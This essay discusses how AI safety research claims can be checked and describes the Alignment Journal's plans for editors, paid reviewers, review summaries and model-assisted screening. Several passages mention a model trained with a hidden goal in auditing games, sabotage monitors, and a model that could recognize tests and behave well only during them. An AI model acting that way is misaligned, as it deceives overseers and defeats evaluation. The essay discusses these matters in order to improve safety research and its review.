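Mathematics allows a stronger check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a proof assistant, in which a small program checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules. Once Lean accepts a proof, a reader only has to check that the formal statement and its assumptions match the paper's, which usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

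People had to check the remaining 400 or so manuscripts in the ordinary way. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 over a sign error the day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). That is 0.4% of the total, but it includes only errors found within a day. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, unless the formal statement contained the same mistake.

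A proof checker doesn't examine how a paper treats other people's work. In August, mathematicians accused OpenAI of misconduct over some of its earlier papers. OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and would make small updates (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026).

Most safety claims can be checked in some way that doesn't depend on whether a reviewer likes the idea, though few can be checked as rigorously as a proof in Lean.

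### What could check a safety claim

| Claim | Possible check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about a safety method | A proof checker | Whether its assumptions hold for real systems |
| A benchmark result | Another team reruns the work and adds new test questions | Whether the benchmark measures the intended behavior |
| An interpretability finding | Researchers change the component and test the predicted effect | Whether the explanation is complete and holds elsewhere |
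| A claim about future systems | Authors make dated predictions and test them on each new generation | Whether the pattern will continue |

A theorem might state that a monitor catches every action that breaks a formal rule. Lean could confirm the proof, but a developer would still need to know whether the rule covers the kinds of sabotage that matter. For a benchmark result, someone other than the authors should supply the new questions. Chen's agents, for example, were trained against one set of deception tests and then tested on another.

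Interpretability findings are harder to check because several explanations can fit the same behavior. Researchers who change a component to test its role should predict the effect in advance and use new prompts. They can also test their method on a model whose secret is known. In an auditing game, for example, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and another team tries to find it, so the second team's answer can be checked. An automated journal such as *Mirror* could require tests like these before it publishes a finding. A method that finds planted goals may still miss goals that arise naturally in training.

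frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, counts auditing games among the tasks whose results anyone can score, and suggests giving such tasks even to AI systems that people don't fully trust. frmsaul also points out that some questions resist this treatment, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

Most claims about future systems depend on that question. Authors can predict how well their technique will work on the next generation of models, then test the prediction when those models appear. Several correct predictions would be real evidence, but weaker evidence about a model that could recognize the tests and behave well only during them, since no earlier model would have posed that problem.

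When nobody can check a conclusion directly, readers can still examine how the researchers reached it. *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating the output of research from evaluating the process behind it. Chen's agents had to write up each method before seeing its score, and could not change the write-up afterwards. Human authors could likewise record their predictions before seeing the results and leave them unchanged.

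A single paper may need several of these checks. Suppose its authors report that a monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts, that it works by reading a particular signal inside the model, and that it will therefore protect much more capable systems. Another team can check the first claim by rerunning the sabotage test, and the second by altering the signal to see whether the monitor fails. Even if both claims hold up, the prediction about more capable systems could still be a guess. A reviewer, human or model, could ask the authors to state the prediction separately and say what result would prove it wrong.

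## A journal designed for alignment research

A reviewer needs knowledge of the subject and time for the paper to ask authors what would prove them wrong. The Alignment Journal plans to look for such reviewers and pay them. It opened to all authors on 22 October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal*. At that point, its home page listed four papers under review. Together they had three of the nine reviewers they needed. The page listed no published papers, so critics can judge only the journal's plans.

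### Editors, money and scope

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay started the journal and run it as managing editors. Eight senior editors set its standards and have the final say on what it publishes, according to the Alignment Journal's September announcement. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, and Benjamin Van Roy, who leads a team at Google DeepMind. The senior editors usually recruit an action editor for each paper, whose job resembles an area chair's. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and Scott Aaronson, can see the whole editorial process but don't normally handle papers. An adviser who agrees to act as ombudsman can hear complaints about the editors.

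The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund contributed some money, and NTT Research, where Riedel is a senior research scientist, provides in-kind support. The founders don't plan to charge authors or readers.

The journal is for papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The claim could be a theorem, an impossibility proof, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". A paper's claims must be correct and add to the understanding of intelligent systems, and the paper must be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. One of the four papers under review is about when a panel of possibly misaligned AI systems can safely approve another system's actions.

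This scope leaves out a lot of safety research. The editors decline benchmark papers without review, so they would probably turn down TASTE. They also decline training techniques that lack a principled basis and are supported mainly by their scores, which could exclude some of the methods that Chen's agents found. The emergent misalignment paper might qualify, since the editors welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier systems, but its authors would have to draw a general lesson from their experiments.

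The journal is also unlikely to review research on AI governance for now, so governance researchers who can't post an unreviewed position paper on arXiv will have to look elsewhere for the acceptance that arXiv requires. The journal does consider technical surveys, and one of the four papers under review is a critical survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. It normally requires a preprint on arXiv or a similar server, but it makes an exception for types of paper that the server doesn't allow. Without the exception, arXiv wouldn't take a computer science survey until a journal had accepted it, and this journal wouldn't consider the survey until it was on arXiv.

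The founders chose a narrow scope partly to protect the journal's reputation. In a comment on their first announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon*, a reader argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would welcome speculative philosophy. The reply was that a journal can review a field well only if it has a good editor in that field, and that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal in a technical field. By September, the journal listed moral philosophy among the subjects it welcomed.

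### Paid reviewers

Conference reviewers usually work unpaid. In April the Alignment Journal proposed paying them roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, and gave one possible scale:

pay = *q*(100 + 20*p*) + 100*w* + 300*a*

Here *p* is the number of pages without appendices, *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one, *w* is how many weeks before the four-week deadline the review arrives, and *a* is 1 if the reviewer also writes the public summary described below. A reviewer would earn $600 for an ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, and $1,500 for an excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early with the summary. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

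The founders tried a simpler pay scale on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. A useful review earned $200 and an excellent one $400. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to reply to the authors. The founders thought this might mean that pay should depend on the whole exchange, though the conference's deadlines may have sped up the first reports. The proposed speed bonus still rewards only an early first report. When the founders described the trial in April, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their opinions of the scheme.

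The pay scale could also reward the wrong kind of model use. A reviewer who had a model write a long, polished report in the first week would earn $1,300 for a 20-page paper if the editor mistook the report for an excellent one. Editors could easily make that mistake, since padding alone raised reviews' ratings at NeurIPS. Reviewers also earn nothing extra for reading appendices, where theorists often put their proofs, because appendices don't count toward the page total. The founders have considered adjusting the page count for papers with long appendices.

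The journal's founders list several risks of paying reviewers. Payment can crowd out goodwill, as it did at Israeli day-care centers, where more parents picked up their children late after the centers introduced a fine. Editors might pay their friends generously. Some government researchers and foreign students can't accept the money, so the journal would let reviewers send it to a charity, which is a weaker incentive. If the payments do harm, the founders say they will change or drop them.

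### Summaries and signatures

Accepting a paper condenses weeks of expert discussion into one word. Publishing the whole discussion keeps the detail, but the founders think it makes people less candid and leaves readers with a long argument to sort through. Their alternative is the reviewer abstract, which they now call a review summary. One reviewer writes a few paragraphs telling prospective readers what the paper adds, what its weaknesses are and who should read it. The summary should warn readers if the authors have not shared the code or data needed to reproduce the work.

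In one paper from ODYSSEY, Aryeh Brill presents a mathematical model in which general capabilities emerge abruptly once an AI system passes a certain size. A hurried reader of the paper's own abstract could mistake this for a forecast about real systems. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, wrote that nothing in the model learns, that the paper doesn't explain why the jump occurs, and that its practical implications are unclear. A policymaker would need to know all of that to decide how much weight to give the result.

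Authors don't have to endorse the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't accept it. Editors wouldn't want to lose a paper that has already passed review, so they have a reason to ask the reviewer for gentler wording. The ODYSSEY summaries caused very little conflict, which may mean that the reviewers were fair or that they were mild.

Naming reviewers could have a similar effect. Under the April plan, reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion, and the journal publishes their names by default only if it accepts the paper. A junior researcher who might one day want a job with the authors has some reason to write a gentle review in case the paper is accepted. But a reviewer who has already been harsh is safest if the paper is rejected. The founders concede that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out. Signing may also make reviewers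 stricter, because they don't want their names on a paper that turns out to be wrong. There is no evidence yet about which effect is strongest.

### Looking beyond the usual reviewers

In a 2016 survey that the founders cite, 75% of journal editors said the hardest part of their job was finding willing reviewers. This is harder in alignment research because the field draws on machine learning, game theory, philosophy and several other fields. A conference can have submitters review each other's papers, but few submitters may know decision theory, for example.

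The Alignment Journal lists papers under review on its website, where anyone can volunteer to review one. Editors assess the volunteers' expertise. Authors can suggest reviewers too, but editors will usually invite at most one of them. Volunteers are likely to care about the paper, but they may also be the author's friends or rivals. The founders expect less bias from volunteers than from reviewers whom authors pick.

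The journal's team is also building a tool that uses language models to suggest reviewers, which they consider their most important use of models in the near term. Many existing tools compare papers using a numerical representation of their content. One of these, SPECTER2, was trained to identify related papers largely from citations. If two groups work on the same idea under different names and never cite each other, such a tool will place their papers far apart. A language model might recognize that the ideas match. A bad suggestion does little harm because the editor can ignore it.

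The founders call the early results promising, but the evidence is anecdotal. A model's reviewer suggestions depend on what people have published about themselves and their work. That could favor well-known researchers over the independent ones the journal hopes to bring in, and an editor would not notice if the model missed a good reviewer.

### Models at desk review

The journal screens each submission in a desk review before an action editor looks for reviewers. The Alignment Journal's April post on AI describes a tool that would look for serious errors, such as a mistake in a calculation or a standard counterargument that the authors ignored. An error would qualify if someone could quote a paragraph or two, explain what is wrong, and have the editor confidently agree.

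At first, only the editor would see the tool's results. If the tool proved accurate, the journal might later return flagged papers to their authors automatically, before an editor read them. Authors could resubmit after confirming they had considered the criticism and fixed any real problem, so a false alarm would take up their time but wouldn't rule out a review.

Zubeldia and colleagues found that models' objections to mathematics are often wrong, so automatic returns would be risky for a journal meant to publish theorems. An author who receives three objections to a proof, two of them mistaken, may spend days responding to them. The founders accept that automatic returns would shift work onto authors, and say this is justified only if the tool is consistently right about significant problems.

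Editors will probably also see the output of text detectors. The founders write that easily recognizable model-written text is, for now, strongly correlated with low quality, although they give no data. An editor would look more closely at a paper with a high score but would not reject it on that basis. LessWrong, by contrast, automatically rejects posts with too much unlabeled model text. The journal's approach is fairer to a researcher who did careful work and had a model write it up, but it takes more of an editor's time.

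One reader of the April plans wanted the journal to have a filter for low-quality AI text from the start, so that there would be time to improve the filter before submissions grew. The founders replied that they expect to reject such papers by hand in the short term and don't know how soon they will need automated help. Another reader suggested that authors put down a deposit large enough to pay reviewers for rejecting a worthless paper. A founder liked the idea but thought universities might balk at it. The founders also pointed to *Quantum*, a ten-year-old physics journal that readily waives its fees and, as far as they know, manages with desk rejection alone.

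### An AI report after the first human reports

Reviewers can already ask a chatbot about a paper, so the journal sees little point in giving them another chatbot's opinion. It may instead buy reports from a specialized service such as Refine, at about $30 each. The founders know of no independent, systematic comparison of these services, and most of the favorable evidence is anecdotal. One user of a rival service, Reviewer3, got better feedback than from an ordinary chatbot, but the service produced new objections each time it reviewed the paper. The journal plans to ask its reviewers whether the reports add anything.

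Reviewers would see the AI report only after filing their own. The delay is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first judgment one encounters. A reviewer who starts with an AI report listing eight statistical objections may spend their time deciding whether those objections are fair and never ask whether the paper's definition of deception makes sense. If every reviewer starts with the same report, they are all likely to neglect the same question. Some respondents to the AAAI-26 survey worried that an AI review could mislead decision-makers in this way even without a vote.

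The Unjournal uses the same safeguard in *Research candidates for evaluation*, a web tool that helps it decide which research to evaluate. One view hides existing scores and analyses until the user has rated the paper.

If reviewers see the AI report only after writing their own, they may learn of a good point too late to investigate it while reading the paper. They may also dismiss a valid objection because they have anchored on their own report, and revising it would mean admitting that they changed their minds.

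The larger gap is that reviewers may consult any model before writing their reports. If three reviewers ask the same chatbot for a paper's weaknesses, delaying the journal's own AI report won't keep their reports independent. ICLR's new requirement that reviewers write their own assessments comes closer to addressing this.

The founders are considering whether to later add private feedback on draft reviews, as at ICLR 2025, and an AI arbitrator for disputes. Editors could check the output of both by hand.

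### Incentives before bans

The journal's tentative rule lets authors, reviewers and editors use models freely, but holds them responsible for every claim they present as their own judgment. A reviewer who passes on a model's mistake is as much at fault as one who repeats a colleague's careless remark. Reviewers must tick a box to say how they used AI, and everyone in the discussion can see the answer.

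The founders think a ban on reviewers' use of models would be impossible to enforce and probably undesirable. They see the main problem as reviewers relying on models for things models do badly, and they think forbidding this would work no better than telling people not to be lazy. They would rather give reviewers more reason to do the job well, through pay, reputation and signed summaries. They also doubt that editors can catch careless reviewers for long by recognizing a model's writing style.

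ICML's experience supports part of this argument, since its watermark evidently missed most violations of the ban. But the ban did reduce model use somewhat. A journal could also combine incentives with a narrow prohibition, such as a ban on letting a model decide the recommendation.

Incentives work only if editors can tell a good review from one that merely looks good. A checkbox about model use won't help much, because it doesn't show which objections came from a model or whether the reviewer checked them. An editor who handles few papers could ask the reviewer to explain one or two objections in conversation.

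### What a small journal can learn

With only 50 papers a year and two or three reviews each, editors could read every review closely and check every error that the desk-review tool reports. If 20 of its first 40 reports were wrong, the tool's true error rate would probably lie between 35% and 65%, which is high enough to rule out automatic returns.

Smaller effects would take much longer to find. Imagine that the founders want to know whether an AI report raises the share of serious errors that reviewers catch from 60% to 70%, and that they plant one error in each paper to find out. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

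16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² = 16 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.1² ≈ 364 papers,

where *p* is the average catch rate and *d* the difference. At 50 papers a year, the experiment would take more than 14 years. The founders acknowledge that they lack the numbers for statistical power and intend to concentrate on tools whose benefits are quick and obvious. For subtler questions they will have to rely on experiments at large conferences, whose papers and reviewers are different.

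The journal has promised to publish its turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. It could do well on all three and still publish false results. Later refutations of its papers would be better evidence of whether its results are reliable, and the journal says it wants to publish them. It does not yet plan to support replications of empirical work. One of the founders argued that replication matters less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, but left the question to the editorial board. A reader asked whether the journal would accept experiments based on their design, before the results were known, to stop authors from publishing only what worked. A founder thought this was a low priority for theoretical work and too cumbersome for exploratory research.

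That answer is reasonable for a theorem, whose truth doesn't depend on how many failed attempts came before it. It is weaker for the studies of misalignment that the journal also welcomes, because a team can try twenty prompts and report only the three that produced alarming behavior. The journal's criteria require proofs to be correct but don't mention checking them by computer.

### Conflicts of interest

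In a small field, the few people who understand a paper may have worked with its authors, compete with them for grants, or hope to join their lab. At least four of the journal's fifteen senior editors and advisers work for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. In April the founders listed the conflict-of-interest policy among the matters still to settle. The September announcement added the ombudsman but did not set out when an editor or reviewer must step aside.

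A reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered the journal money to make their own kind of research more prestigious. One of the founders answered that the risk of bias, and the appearance of it, would outweigh the benefit. The journal would need a disclosure on every paper by the company's employees and rules to keep editors and reviewers impartial. The founder was more open to personal donations from the companies' current and former employees. Those donors may hold company shares, so their gifts would raise some of the same concerns.

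Recruiting reviewers from neighboring fields should help, because a statistician with no ties to alignment research has less to gain or lose from the review's outcome. But an outsider may not know which assumptions alignment researchers already dispute. Pairing an outsider with a specialist would address both problems better than using two outsiders or two specialists.

### The Unjournal and company safety reports

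The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research that is already public, and publishes their reports and ratings. It covers economics, forecasting and policy research, including AI governance, which the Alignment Journal mostly leaves out. It doesn't accept or reject papers, so authors can't suppress an unwelcome evaluation by withdrawing their paper.

The Unjournal's *AI LLM policy* requires evaluators to stand by everything in their reports as their own judgment and to verify any point an AI tool raises. According to the Alignment Journal, The Unjournal encourages evaluators to use models for extensive checks that nobody could do by hand, but discourages using them for overall ratings. Evaluators must disclose what they did, ideally with a link to the model's output. This link is much more useful to an editor than a disclosure checkbox, because the editor can see which objections the model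 supplied and whether the evaluator changed them.

The Alignment Journal modeled its rule on this one, and the two projects share people. David Reinstein of The Unjournal co-wrote several of the journal's announcements, so The Unjournal would not be a fully independent judge of how well the journal works.

The Unjournal has also compared its evaluators' ratings with those of five models, using between 33 and 45 papers. Ratings from the strongest two, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with each other. Older or smaller models did much worse. The sample is too small to measure agreement precisely. If 40 papers gave a correlation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.63, or from slight to fairly strong agreement. The papers also came from The Unjournal's own fields, so the result may not carry over to alignment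 research, where models did poorly on TASTE. The Unjournal has not used the models' ratings in its evaluations.

Neither organization is set up to check the safety reports that AI companies publish with their models. The Alignment Journal declines tests of a model's capabilities or tendencies unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance, and most of The Unjournal's work is in social science. Readers of these reports still depend on whichever outside evaluators the company gives access to. The Unjournal's disclosure rule would suit those evaluators too. If they followed it, a regulator could see whether an evaluator had read the transcripts of a sabotage test or had asked a model, perhaps one from the same company, to summarize them.
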